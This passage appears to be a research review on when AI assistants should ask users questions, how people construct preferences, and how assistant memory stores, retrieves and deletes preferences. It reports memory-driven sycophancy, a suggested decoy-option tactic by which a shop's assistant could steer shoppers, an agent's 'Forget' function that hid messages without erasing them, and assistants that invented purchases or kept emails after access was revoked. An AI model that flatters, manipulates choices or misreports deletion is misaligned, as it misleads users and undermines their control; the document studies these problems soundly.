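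Most of these results come from simulated users, and real people are less patient and less consistent. The simulated person in *ADAPT* answers the 22nd question about breakfast as readily as the first. It also has a complete list of preferences from the start. CoShop, a shopping test, is instead designed for users who do not yet know what they want.

A model can also overfit to the simulated user it trained with. STaR-GATE's 72% success rate fell to 65% when a different model simulated the user, and to 62% with a third. Li and colleagues compared simulated and real users. The simulations predicted well which interview methods would work best for articles and email addresses, but not for moral questions.

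The real participants also contradicted themselves. One said that an email address didn't need a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted an ordinary address that had one. GPT-4 correctly guessed that this person would accept it, but the newer GPT-4o took the earlier answer too literally and guessed wrong.

A bad interviewer can also frustrate people. One participant told Mixtral, another model in the study, that they loved post-apocalyptic fiction. Mixtral was still asking about the subject more than ten questions later. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about how running builds resilience in difficult times.

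Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence that people may welcome questions. They had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with an AI assistant. Users of CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the model it was based on and took 10.4% less time. One praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", which suggests that questions can help people form preferences as well as report them.

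In the same study, some participants used the original model with an instruction to ask questions, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM also asked questions, and its users finished 15.6% sooner than this group, but one CollabLLM user still complained of having to repeat information.

These participants had reasons to be patient. They earned $10 per conversation, had to complete at least eight turns, and were writing something personal, which most people expect to be involved in. GATE's participants were also paid, and their only task was to answer questions. Neither study tested people who had handed over an errand and gone into a meeting, so both probably underestimate how disruptive questions are.

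Asking also has to lead to a better result. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that in software tasks with simulated users, performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, and that it matters whether users can answer them. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) describes two small models that quickly learned when to ask but remained poor at using the answers. A question is worse for the user than a guess if the model uses the answer badly, because the user has spent time answering and still gets the wrong result.

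## CoShop, a shopping test for users who do not yet know what they want

People often form a preference only while being asked about it, and how they are asked can affect what they end up preferring. The simulated users in most tests of question-asking do not form preferences this way.

### Two answers from the same gambler

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, ran an experiment on the balcony of a Las Vegas casino, with a professional dealer, a roulette wheel and real stakes. In the first half of the game, players chose between two bets at a time. In the second half, they saw the same bets one by one and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The rules made an honest price the best strategy. One pair of bets looked like this:

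| | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 1 in 12 | 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 10 in 12 | 5 chips |

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, so someone who prefers the safer one should ask a higher price for it. With favourable bets like these, players chose the safer bet 229 times out of 484, but in 185 of those 229 cases, or 81%, they then put a higher price on the long shot. The reverse inconsistency occurred in only 25 of the other 255 cases, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people setting a price start from the prize and don't lower it enough to allow for the risk.

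Economists tried hard to make this effect go away, according to Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995). David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit it and found it again. It disappeared only in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. It also fell from 41% of cases to 24% when the prizes were things like a dinner for two instead of money, probably because a price in dollars no longer drew attention to a prize in dollars.

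The effect also appears outside gambling. In another experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life. Other people saw the same two programmes with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives.

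An assistant can't settle a preference like this by inference alone. Suppose it has to pick one of the casino bets for a player, and it has a perfect model of that player. It can predict that the player would choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. It still doesn't know which bet to pick, because the player's behaviour supports both.

The wording of a questionnaire would partly determine the user's answer. A traveller might write that a lie-in is worth at most $50, but then choose the later of two flights for $80 more after seeing them side by side. An assistant that stored the $50 figure would wrongly book the earlier flight next time.

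### A shopper who has never heard of lug depth

People may also lack a preference because they don't know enough about the subject. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of someone buying hiking boots for the first time. Lug depth, the height of the ridges on the sole, affects which ground the boots can handle, but a beginner who has never heard of it can't answer a question about it. Their test, CoShop, sorts a product's features by what a shopper needs in order to form a preference:

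- For a *search feature*, such as the colour of a dress, a question is enough.
- For an *experience feature*, such as the style of its collar, the shopper has to see examples.
- For a *credence feature*, such as the type of fabric, the shopper needs an explanation.

The same feature can be of different types for different shoppers. To check this, Saracay and colleagues had 25 people, most of them young, imagine buying a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question, say that they didn't care, or request examples or an explanation. All 25 requested help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The study is small, and some people may have requested examples out of curiosity, but it supports the idea that questions alone often aren't enough.

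Each simulated shopper in CoShop is based on a real customer in data from the clothing chain H&M, the film site MovieLens or the book site Goodreads. The target is the last thing the customer bought, read or rated highly, and its features are the shopper's preferences. At first the shopper knows only a few of these preferences, on average about four out of 37 for clothes. If the target has a collar and collars are an experience feature, the shopper answers a question about necklines with "I'm not sure yet". When shown a dress with a round neck, the shopper realises that they want a collar.

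The customer's purchase history determines the type of each feature. If 10% of the catalogue is black but more than 20% of the customer's purchases are, the shopper can say immediately that they want black. If the customer bought black clothes at between half and twice the catalogue's rate, the shopper needs examples, and if the rate was lower, the shopper needs an explanation. This rule is crude because it makes price a search feature for only 14 of the 100 clothes shoppers. The other 86 can't state a budget when an assistant asks for one, although most real shoppers could.

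An assistant has up to five turns to talk to the shopper, during which it can ask 20 questions and show ten items. It then searches the catalogue more thoroughly and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences formed so far, and the assistant succeeds if that item is the target.

Saracay and colleagues tested five models, all of which now have stronger successors. They also ran two easier versions of the test, one in which the shopper states every preference at the start and one in which the shopper can answer any question. The table shows how often clothes shoppers ended up with the target.

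| Model | Shopper states everything | Shopper can answer any question | CoShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 84% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 68% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 70% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 55% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 45% | 26% |

GPT-5.2's score fell by 13 percentage points when it had to ask for the shopper's preferences, and by another 28 when the shopper couldn't always answer. Its score of 56% was the highest in the test. GPT-4.1 mini had the highest scores for films (46%) and books (20%).

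The scoring is strict because it gives no credit for a similar dress, which might make a real shopper just as happy. On a scale that does give credit for similarity, GPT-5.2 scored about 92 out of 100 for clothes, though even a random pick from roughly matching items scored 68.

### Twenty questions about a black dress

In one sample conversation, the shopper wants a simple A-line dress without a hood or pockets. GPT-5.2 replies with eight numbered questions, including ones about the occasion and the budget. The shopper says the dress is for everyday wear and should be plain black, but isn't sure about the length, sleeves, neckline or price, and asks about the fabrics. After GPT-5.2 explains them, the shopper chooses cotton.

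GPT-5.2 then uses the rest of its 20 questions without once looking at the catalogue. It checks several times that the shopper wants no pockets, and it asks whether to rule out ruffles completely. The target dress has a frilled collar, so a shopper who said yes would have eliminated it before seeing it.

Some of the shopper's uncertain answers have other causes. This shopper has no preference about sleeve length. The uncertain answer about necklines was a simulator error, because the shopper should have been able to answer that question.

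Finally, GPT-5.2 searches the catalogue and shows six black dresses. None is right, but the shopper's reactions are more useful than most of the earlier answers. The shopper now wants a collar, a gathered waist and a price under $40, and has "just realized" that stretch matters. GPT-5.2 searches again and finds the target, a cotton dress for $33.88. The conversation lasted ten turns. The main test allows only five, and at the same pace it would have ended before GPT-5.2 showed any dresses.

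Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed with the same shopper. It asked about the dress and explained the fabrics, but ended the conversation without showing any dresses. Its summary listed "no strong preference" for the budget, although the shopper had only said that they weren't sure yet. Sonnet had treated an unformed preference as indifference. Unlike an indifferent user, someone who hasn't formed a preference may reject the assistant's choice as soon as they see it.

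### Why the assistants failed

Saracay and colleagues fault the assistants for doing too little to teach shoppers. No model led shoppers to form more than 54% of their possible preferences on average, and none regularly explained features unless asked. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and used a fifth of its questions to confirm things shoppers had already said.

A shopper who has learned little gives the assistant less information to search with and is also worse at recognising the right item. GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommendations for 65% of clothes shoppers, but some of those shoppers picked a different item.

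The best evidence for this diagnosis is that GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced the assistants' descriptions of items with complete ones. Access to the customer's purchase history didn't help either of the two models tested with it.

The diagnosis fits clothes better than films and books. Even when the shopper stated everything at the start, GPT-5.2 succeeded with only 31% of films and 60% of books, so part of the problem in those categories was the search. Some of CoShop's apparent findings are also built into its rules, which make examples and explanations work where questions fail. And a simulated shopper will read a list of every feature in the catalogue, which would bore most people.

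### When an assistant finishes too soon

*Position: Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure when people use AI for writing, studying and personal advice. They often start with a vague goal, which they would normally make more specific by working on the task. An assistant that finishes the task immediately takes away that opportunity. The name comes from the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and falls asleep while it floods the room.

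The paper, by four researchers at MIT, names three ways this goes wrong. Suppose a tired user asks for a week in Portugal and the assistant books seven towns in seven days.

- *Premature execution* means acting before the user has worked out what they want. The assistant has paid for the hotels before the user realises that they need a rest.
- *False satisfaction* means that the user is pleased at first but worse off later. The itinerary looks impressive until the third train.
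- *Anchoring* means that an early suggestion limits what the user goes on to consider. The user cuts the trip to five towns and never thinks of spending the week on a beach.

Jo and colleagues also propose a way to measure each failure. For premature execution, they would combine how firmly the assistant committed itself, how unclear the user was and how much revision followed. They would measure false satisfaction as the drop in the user's satisfaction between the end of the task and some later date, and anchoring by how closely the final result resembles the assistant's early suggestions. The last measure is flawed because a first suggestion that was exactly right would also score as strong anchoring.

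Jo and colleagues criticise CollabLLM and STaR-GATE, two methods for training models to ask questions, for assuming that users have a fixed goal for the questions to uncover. The assistance game makes the same assumption. They wrote a set of requests and compared the two models' replies. CollabLLM often finished too early. For example, it gave one student a full worked solution to an algebra problem without addressing the student's confusion about what the method meant. STaR-GATE often asked irrelevant questions. When a user wanted to improve a paragraph about a girl practising football, it asked about the user's social life.

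The researchers invented these cases and judged the replies themselves, and they didn't measure how often each fault occurs. The cases show that both methods can fail in these ways, but they are weak evidence of how the methods compare with other models.

Jo and colleagues point out that the argument matters more for a personal assistant than for a chatbot, because a premature action may be irreversible.

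### Power over the options

CoShop rewards assistants that show options early, but an early option can anchor the user. If people form preferences by looking at the options they are shown, whoever selects those options has some power over what people come to want.

People may be especially easy to influence in this way when they choose between options. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* finds that context affects people's choices more than it affects the prices they are willing to pay. One well-known example is the *attraction effect*, in which adding an inferior version of one option makes the original more popular. Suppose a shopper is deciding between a plain dress for $30 and a lined one for $60. If an assistant adds a nearly identical lined dress for $75, the $60 one looks like a bargain. A shop's own assistant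 could do this to increase sales without saying anything false.

CoShop can't detect whether an assistant steers shoppers' preferences, because its simulated shoppers' preferences are fixed before the conversation starts. Seeing a V-neck dress can make a simulated shopper realise that they want a collar, but it can't make them start to like V-necks, as it might with a real person. The simulated shopper discovers preferences but doesn't really construct them in Slovic's sense. A high score would therefore show that an assistant helps people find what suits them, but not that it doesn't change their preferences.

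Medicine has a similar problem. Slovic cites the philosopher MacLean, who argued that doctors help construct a patient's preference when they explain the possible treatments. MacLean thought they should do this consciously and avoid dominating the patient, but had no simple rules for how.

A shopping assistant could at least show varied options, including a cheap one, and explain how it chose them. It could also ask, as in the casino study, which of two dresses the user prefers and, separately, what they would pay for each. If the answers conflict, the user's preference isn't settled, and the assistant should buy only something they can return.

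Asking questions instead wouldn't remove this power, since the road-safety answers depended on the form of the question. Acting without asking wouldn't remove it either, because a finished booking can also anchor the user. FilmFinder, Shneiderman's film browser, reduced the problem by letting people move the sliders themselves, but they also had to do more of the work.

### Errands with nothing to discover

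For many errands, users already know what they want, such as more of the same cat litter or a prescription collected before the pharmacy closes. Slovic applies the theory to options that are "important, complex, and perhaps unfamiliar", such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. A weekly grocery order also provides repetition and feedback, two of the conditions under which the gamblers' inconsistency disappeared.

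Psychologists disagree about how common constructed preferences are. Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, argues that much of the evidence for them instead reflects people's difficulty in judging trade-offs and the value of a single feature on its own. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on that paper, summarises Simonson's further claims that researchers chose methods likely to produce the effect, and that stable preferences are common. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) replies that a preference can be both constructed and stable. Whichever side is right, an assistant can reuse a stable preference, constructed or not, and should be wary of answers about difficult trade-offs.

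Even an unfamiliar purchase may need less teaching than CoShop assumes. A beginner needs boots that grip on the paths they will walk, and an assistant can work out the right sole by asking where they are going, without asking for an opinion on lug depth. This wouldn't work with CoShop's shoppers, because they have preferences about features but no purpose behind them. An explanation is more useful when the user has to make a trade-off, such as between grip in mud and comfort on roads.

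Constructed preferences therefore partly support the strong claim about autonomy, since people will keep facing unfamiliar choices however capable their assistants become. But the claim also depends on people caring enough about the result to want a say in it. Jo and colleagues accept that users like quick answers and may not want to be slowed down. Someone preparing for a first trek in Nepal may be glad to learn about boots, while a parent who needs a pair by Saturday for a school trip may be happy with whatever the assistant picks.

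## Stored preferences: two tests of what memory can replace

An assistant that has bought a child's boots before doesn't need to ask for the shoe size, unless the child has grown. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the newer personal agents all keep information from earlier conversations, partly to save users from repeating themselves. In October 2026, two groups of researchers tested how far these records can replace questions, one for the details of everyday errands and the other for how people want an assistant to behave.

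### From a remark to a later booking

Assistants keep preferences in several ways and often combine them:

- *Saved notes* are short statements such as "prefers aisle seats". The assistant writes one when the user tells it to remember something, or when the software picks out a fact as useful.
- *Summaries* condense long conversations, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.
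- *Search over past chats* leaves the old messages as they are. The software turns each message into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, and fetches the closest matches to a new request.
- *Inferred profiles* draw on connected accounts, such as email, calendars and shopping histories.

Users explicitly ask for few of these records. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a study in which chatbots had created 96% of the stored memories on their own and 4% on a user's explicit instruction.

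Suppose a user planning a work trip tells an assistant, "No flights before nine, I do the school run." Two months later, the user asks the same assistant for a flight to a wedding on a Saturday in August. The remark can affect that booking only if four steps succeed.

1. **The remark.** The user has to reveal the preference. Many people would never mention it and would just change the booking themselves.
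2. **Storage.** The software has to record it accurately. A note that reads "dislikes flights before nine" leaves out the reason, and with it the clue that the rule applies only on school days.
3. **Retrieval.** The note has to reach the model at the right moment. A search based on "flight to the wedding" may find old messages about weddings and miss the one about school.
4. **Use.** The model has to decide whether the note applies, and then act on it. It might ignore the note, or it might follow it on a Saturday in August and rule out the only flight that arrives in time.

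If the assistant never stores the preference or never finds it, the user is no worse off than with an assistant that has no memory. A bad note can do more harm, because the assistant may rely on it instead of asking.

### What a phone's history can settle

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated iPhone with 26 invented apps. The phone belonged to a fictional user, Jordan Avery. Each agent received a log of 3,051 things Jordan had done, such as booking restaurants, making payments, sending messages and working out. The agent tapped and typed on the screen, and it could send Jordan a question at any time. A language model played Jordan and answered only what the agent asked.

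All 130 requests leave out details that matter to Jordan. For "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", an agent can work out the restaurant from the log, but not the time or the number of guests. Human reviewers checked that every missing detail was either recoverable from the log or known only to Jordan. On average, a request left out about two details that were recoverable from the log and 0.9 that only Jordan knew. An agent succeeded at a task only if it got everything right.

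| Agent | Tasks fully right | Accuracy on details in the log | Accuracy on details only Jordan knew | Share of details only Jordan knew that it never asked about | Share of its requests for information that were needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 76% | 51% | 56% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 74% | 42% | 74% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 69% | 40% | 76% | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 73% | 39% | 84% | 25% |
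| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32% | 68% | 33% | 74% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 68% | 21% | 89% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26% | 62% | 29% | 79% | 29% |

The agents were good at operating the phone. Claude Opus 5 carried out 92% of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but fewer than half of its tasks came out entirely as Jordan wanted. Every agent failed to ask most of the necessary questions, and at least a fifth of what each one asked for was irrelevant, already in the log, or repeated. Their questions were nearly always clear and answerable, so the agents' weakness was in deciding when to ask.

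Ning and colleagues read the failed attempts of two agents, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. Sometimes the agent didn't notice that there was a choice to make. When Jordan wanted a round trip for "a few days coming up", one agent accepted the dates the app had filled in. In other cases, the agent noticed the gap and guessed. When Jordan requested a ride "with friends", the agent assumed a group of at most four and booked a car one seat too small. In its written reasoning, Qwen often considered asking Jordan but then settled on a guess.

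Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when Jordan's usual choice was unavailable, probably because an error message is harder to overlook than a missing detail. Even then they didn't always ask. One agent ran ten different searches for a ribeye steak that the shop no longer sold, although Jordan would have accepted a strip steak from another shop.

The researchers also varied how much of the log an agent could see. With the 50 most relevant events, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on recoverable details rose from 35% to 63%, and adding the rest of the log didn't improve it further. Its accuracy on the details only Jordan knew barely changed, as expected, because those details were never in the log. As the log grew, Qwen asked fewer needless questions, but the share of Jordan-only details it asked about also fell, from 34% to 21%. Background passages from Wikipedia had a similar effect on models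 that faced ambiguous questions.

Two agents also took the test with an extra step that required them to look for missing details and ask about them before starting. Claude Sonnet 5 then asked about 85% of the details only Jordan knew, up from 26%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 54%. But more than half of its requests were now unnecessary. Over the whole test, it made roughly 180 more requests and succeeded on 19 more errands. The extra questions are worthwhile only if sorting out a failed errand is more trouble than answering nine or ten questions.

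*iPrefBench* probably exaggerates the harm of guessing. Where possible, its correct answers differ from the apps' default settings, whereas real defaults exist because they suit many people. Even so, guesses often worked. Kimi K3 asked about only 16% of the details known only to Jordan but got 39% of them right. The test also leaves out unclear preferences, which are common in practice. When the log contained weak or mixed evidence of a preference, reviewers changed the log to make the preference clear. A real traveller may have chosen six aisle seats and four window seats, and an assistant then has to decide whether that is enough evidence of a preference.

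### Remembering how much to do before asking

An *interaction preference* is a preference about how an assistant works with its user. For example, of two users who want the same restaurant, one may want to approve the reservation, while the other may only want to hear when it's done. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants can learn such preferences over four simulated months.

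The test covers 14 aspects of an assistant's behaviour, each with two or three settings. For autonomy, they are:

- get approval before writing a draft, changing a record or contacting anyone
- do routine work alone, but get approval for important changes and for anything that goes to other people
- do everything alone and report afterwards

Users also differ in how they want the assistant to handle missing information. Some want it to fill gaps with sensible defaults, some want all its questions at once, and others want one question at a time.

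The four simulated users are disguised versions of characters from the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. Each user can want different settings at work and in personal life, and each changes five settings because something the assistant did had bad consequences. For example, someone whose assistant sends a message too early may want to approve messages from then on. Over 99 sessions, the users reacted to what the assistant did without ever naming the setting they wanted, as people tend to. The assistant then had to choose the right settings in new sessions using only its memory.

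The researchers combined four language models with four memory systems. With file memory, a model condenses older conversations into a text file, and the assistant reads the whole file every time. Simple search looks through the original messages. Mem0 and MemOS, two widely available systems, extract memories from the conversations and search those. The table gives averages over the four models.

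| Memory | Right setting | Right both at work and in personal life, where these differ | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Simple search | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| File memory | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Assistant told the right setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Choosing at random would give the right setting 45.2% of the time, so even after four months the three search-based systems had barely helped the assistant choose how to behave. The main problem was retrieval. In samples of what the models had read before choosing, a relevant interaction preference appeared in 7 of 334 cases with the search-based systems, compared with 60 of 111 with file memory.

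In one case, a user objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant. All four systems stored the objection. Simple search later found the reminder but not the objection, and Mem0 and MemOS returned other past events, so the assistant again chose to contact the user unprompted. These systems use the user's latest message as the search query. A message about a task probably resembles earlier messages about tasks much more than it resembles a complaint about being disturbed.

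File memory avoids this problem because the model reads the whole file. It also kept up better with changes, but it did worse than no memory at keeping work and personal life apart. One user wanted to handle personal matters one topic at a time, but wanted everything organised in a single reply at work. The file listed the personal rule under a general heading, and with three of the four models the assistant then followed it at work every time.

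Even when an assistant had the right setting, it didn't always follow it. One assistant that correctly chose to hide its reasoning still added a section headed "Why that day" with three reasons. Assistants meant to ask for missing information mostly asked too little and relied on assumptions. After a correct choice, 60% of replies followed the setting well for the five hardest settings, compared with 95% for the others. A perfect memory wouldn't fix this, because the behavior comes from the model.

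Four characters from television comedies are a small and unusual sample, and real people may be less consistent or easier to please. Comparing the memory systems is still informative because they all served the same four users.

An earlier test from the same group, *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suggests what models can do when retrieval isn't a problem. It defines 31 settings for 14 aspects of behaviour, and gives the model a sample of past interaction that shows how the user reacted. Models given this sample matched users' preferences 18.5% better than models without it, and ratings of the overall experience were 7.6% higher. The users were simulated and language models gave the ratings, though five volunteers who rated 20 of the conversations broadly agreed with the models' ratings.

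In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that contact people unprompted. They trained a small model on simulated days in the lives of 1,000 invented people, labelled with five kinds of preference: when to make contact, which areas of life matter most, how much to do alone, how to phrase things and how to adapt to different situations. The model then adapted to each user's feedback through *activation steering*, which shifts the numbers inside the network towards responses the user liked and away from those they rejected.

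In tests with simulated users, training on the 1,000 people raised how often the model correctly chose whether to speak up or stay silent from 14% to 82%. Ratings of its interactions rose from 0.80 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering added only about 0.02 to the rating, so most of the improvement came from knowing what people in general want rather than from learning about the individual. Giving the model the five most relevant past interactions to read, instead of steering it, cut the rating to about 0.72, which was worse than with no training. In a separate study, 34 real people judged illustrated scenarios. They more often preferred the personalised assistant and reported more trust in it as it adapted.

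### A question that serves four tasks

Memory makes questions more valuable because the assistant can use each answer again. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure which seat a traveller wants (*p* = 0.95), the difference between a right result and a wrong one is 10 (*v* + *L*), and a question costs the traveller 1 (*c*). By the rule for asking derived from Horvitz's work, the answer is worth only 0.5 for a single flight, so the assistant should just book. If the same answer settles *n* flights, the assistant should ask when

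*n*(1 − *p*)(*v* + *L*) > *c*.

For four flights, the answer is worth 2, so the question is worth asking. It would also be worth asking for three flights, but for two the assistant would only break even.

This calculation assumes that the stored answer stays right. Let *s* be the share of later flights for which it does. The first flight gains the full benefit of the answer, but each later one gains only the difference between the stored answer's accuracy and that of the assistant's ordinary guess. The condition becomes

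(1 − *p*)(*v* + *L*) + (*n* − 1)(*s* − *p*)(*v* + *L*) > *c*.

If the stored answer is right for 99% of later flights, asking once is worth 0.5 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.7, and the assistant should still ask. If the answer is right for only 90% of them, each later use loses 0.5 compared with guessing, and the traveller would have been better off not being asked. For four flights, the stored answer has to be right about 97% of the time for asking to be worthwhile. An assistant can avoid the loss by treating a stored answer as evidence and returning to its ordinary guess when there are signs that the answer no longer applies.

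The calculation also assumes that the assistant would repeat a wrong guess on all four flights. But if the traveller notices the first wrong seat and complains, the assistant can store the complaint. Asking would then have prevented only one mistake, so it is worth 0.5 again and the assistant should act first. Memory therefore strengthens the case for acting without asking when users can easily see and correct mistakes. Asking early is easier to justify when the user is unlikely to notice a mistake.

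Many of the details that only Jordan knew, such as how many people are coming to dinner tomorrow, matter on only one occasion. Storing these answers won't reduce the number of questions the assistant has to ask later, however good its memory is.

### Old rules and other people's tastes

*iPrefBench* includes a few requests for which old habits are misleading. Jordan asks the agent to start recording "my usual morning workout". The log shows many morning runs, but for the past month Jordan has gone cycling instead. One agent took the runs to be the usual workout and started recording a run. A person looking at the last two weeks of the log would probably have got it right, so the agent failed because it lacked ability, not information.

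Other changes don't show up in the records. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling a tool that collects research papers to fetch only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in the field then began appearing as preprints and company reports, which the tool left out for months. Nothing looked wrong, because "the only symptom of a rule like that is an absence". Illingworth eventually read the memory file, after colleagues repeatedly sent papers that the tool should have found.

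Illingworth also cites a report from Anthropic on two models that played the video game *Pokémon Red*. One kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine files and won four badges. The models may have differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that a smaller memory works better. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, likewise warns that accumulated memories have a downside and recommends cleaning them up regularly.

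An assistant can let old preferences fade. In Xuan and colleagues' system, a preference loses strength when no recent feedback supports it. If it lost 10% a month, it would have about 28% of its strength left after a year. Fading would have helped with Illingworth's rule, but it would be dangerous for a nut allergy, which matters just as much after a year without a mention. The assistant could instead ask the user every year or so whether an old rule still holds, which would be little burden.

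A current preference can also be irrelevant to the task. Someone who loves spicy food may want a mild menu for a toddler's birthday party. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tested models with more than 8,000 preferences and found that the models widely overused stored information about users. It attributes this partly to sparse memories, which oversimplify the user, and partly to requests unrelated to any stored memory. If the software retrieves a memory anyway, the model tends to use it. *PairPref* (2026) also tests whether a stored preference suits the task.

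*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 participants judge answers to their own questions, including some answers that drew on their stored memories. The participants didn't consistently prefer the answers that used their memories, and they liked heavily personalised answers less. Automatic judges favoured personalised answers more often than the participants did, so a company that relies on such judges could personalise its assistant more than its users want.

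Some records reflect somebody else's preferences. If a parent searches for dinosaur documentaries for a six-year-old, the assistant may later add dinosaur museums to a trip the parent is taking alone. The traveller's forty cheap flights likewise reflected the employer's budget and showed little about the traveller. Waiting for a repeated pattern doesn't solve this, because the child may want dinosaurs every day for a year. Asking who each search is for would be tiresome, so the assistant would do better to wait until the profile is about to affect a decision and then ask whether the parent likes dinosaurs too.

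### Memory and flattery

A user's stored opinions can also make an assistant *sycophantic*, meaning that it puts agreement with the user ahead of being correct. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) used artificial conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, and later tested whether the model gave the correct answer. Across three memory systems and five language models, models with a memory system were more sycophantic than models that read the old conversations in full.

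Much of the increase came from extracting memories from the conversation. Suppose a traveller insists that fares always fall in the last week before a flight, and the assistant explains why this is wrong. If the software stores only "believes fares fall in the last week", it loses the correction. The assistant may later treat the note as a fact about fares, or as a hint about what the traveller wants to hear, and put off buying the ticket. The researchers propose storing the assistant's side of the conversation as well, or keeping a summary of the whole exchange.

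*PersistBench* (2026) identifies three types of memory that can lead to flattery: strong beliefs, preferences tied to the user's identity and claims of expertise. For example, an assistant that has stored "experienced hiker" might approve a route that is too hard for the user. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds a case in which the memory doesn't exist. The user refers to something they supposedly said before, and the model goes along with it instead of pointing out that it has no record of it. If a user asks for "the hotel I told you I loved" and the assistant has no record of one, it should ask which hotel the user means.

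Memory doesn't always make models more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked user profiles to more agreement in several models, but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was poor at building profiles. User information didn't make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic either. Most of this research concerns answers to questions, so it is less clear how much sycophancy affects errands.

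### Seeing, correcting and deleting what is stored

The phrase "You're in control" appears five times in OpenAI's documentation about memory, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Users have less control than this suggests if they don't know what the software has stored. In the study that found few memories were created on users' instructions, 28% of the memories contained information that European privacy law classes as sensitive.

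Users who can see their records can catch mistakes in them. This matters most for profiles that an assistant builds from connected accounts, because there is no user statement to check the record against. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts at Meta about its assistant Muse, which had given users made-up information about purchases and sent them chats that seemed meant for other people. An invented purchase in a profile could lead an assistant to buy the wrong thing repeatedly.

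How easily a user can correct a preference depends on how the assistant stores it. A text file is the easiest to correct, since the user can open it and delete a line. If the assistant searches past chats instead, a user who says "I don't mind early flights any more" only adds a message to an archive that still contains the old rule, and a later search may find either one. Activation steering stores a preference as a set of numbers that no user could read, although new feedback can change it.

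Notebookcheck's *What AI secretly remembers about you and how to make it forget* explains that deleting a chat in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude doesn't erase the facts the assistant saved from it. These assistants also have separate controls for memory and for training on conversations. Rojas (2026) reports in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* that, according to OpenAI's help pages, a memory summary built from a deleted chat can survive for up to 30 days.

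In October 2026, an investigation found that the "Forget" function of one personal agent hid messages from the user without erasing them. WebWire's *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, a press release about work by the Canadian AI institute Mila and the software organisation Mozilla, mentions the finding but doesn't name the agent. Hiding a message can be worse than leaving it visible, because users who think it is gone have no reason to look for it or correct it.

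Disconnecting an account may not remove what an assistant has already copied from it. The AI Incident Database records a case from August 2026 in which the assistant Instinct kept copies of a user's emails and went on using them after the user, Claire Vo, had switched off its access to Google. The last stored email dated from before the disconnection, so there is no evidence that Instinct still had access to the account.

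Non-users have even less control. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Muse's memory may include information about its users' friends, relatives and contacts. A guest's allergy is worth storing for an assistant that books dinner, but the guest may not know about the record and has no account through which to delete it.

Mila and Mozilla have developed two tools that could make such problems easier to find. The *Agent Memory System Card* is a standard form on which a company states what its system remembers, where it keeps the information, and what users can view, edit and delete. HEAMS tests memory systems on performance, efficiency, privacy, security and users' control over their data. Developers have mostly tested how quickly and accurately a memory system helps an agent answer questions, so a system could score well even if its delete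 function didn't work.

An assistant that actually deletes a preference will have to ask about it again. Being asked again for a shoe size is a nuisance, but a host who mentions a quarrel with a brother to get a quiet table may prefer that the assistant use the information once and not keep it.

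## Experiments on what users expect of an assistant

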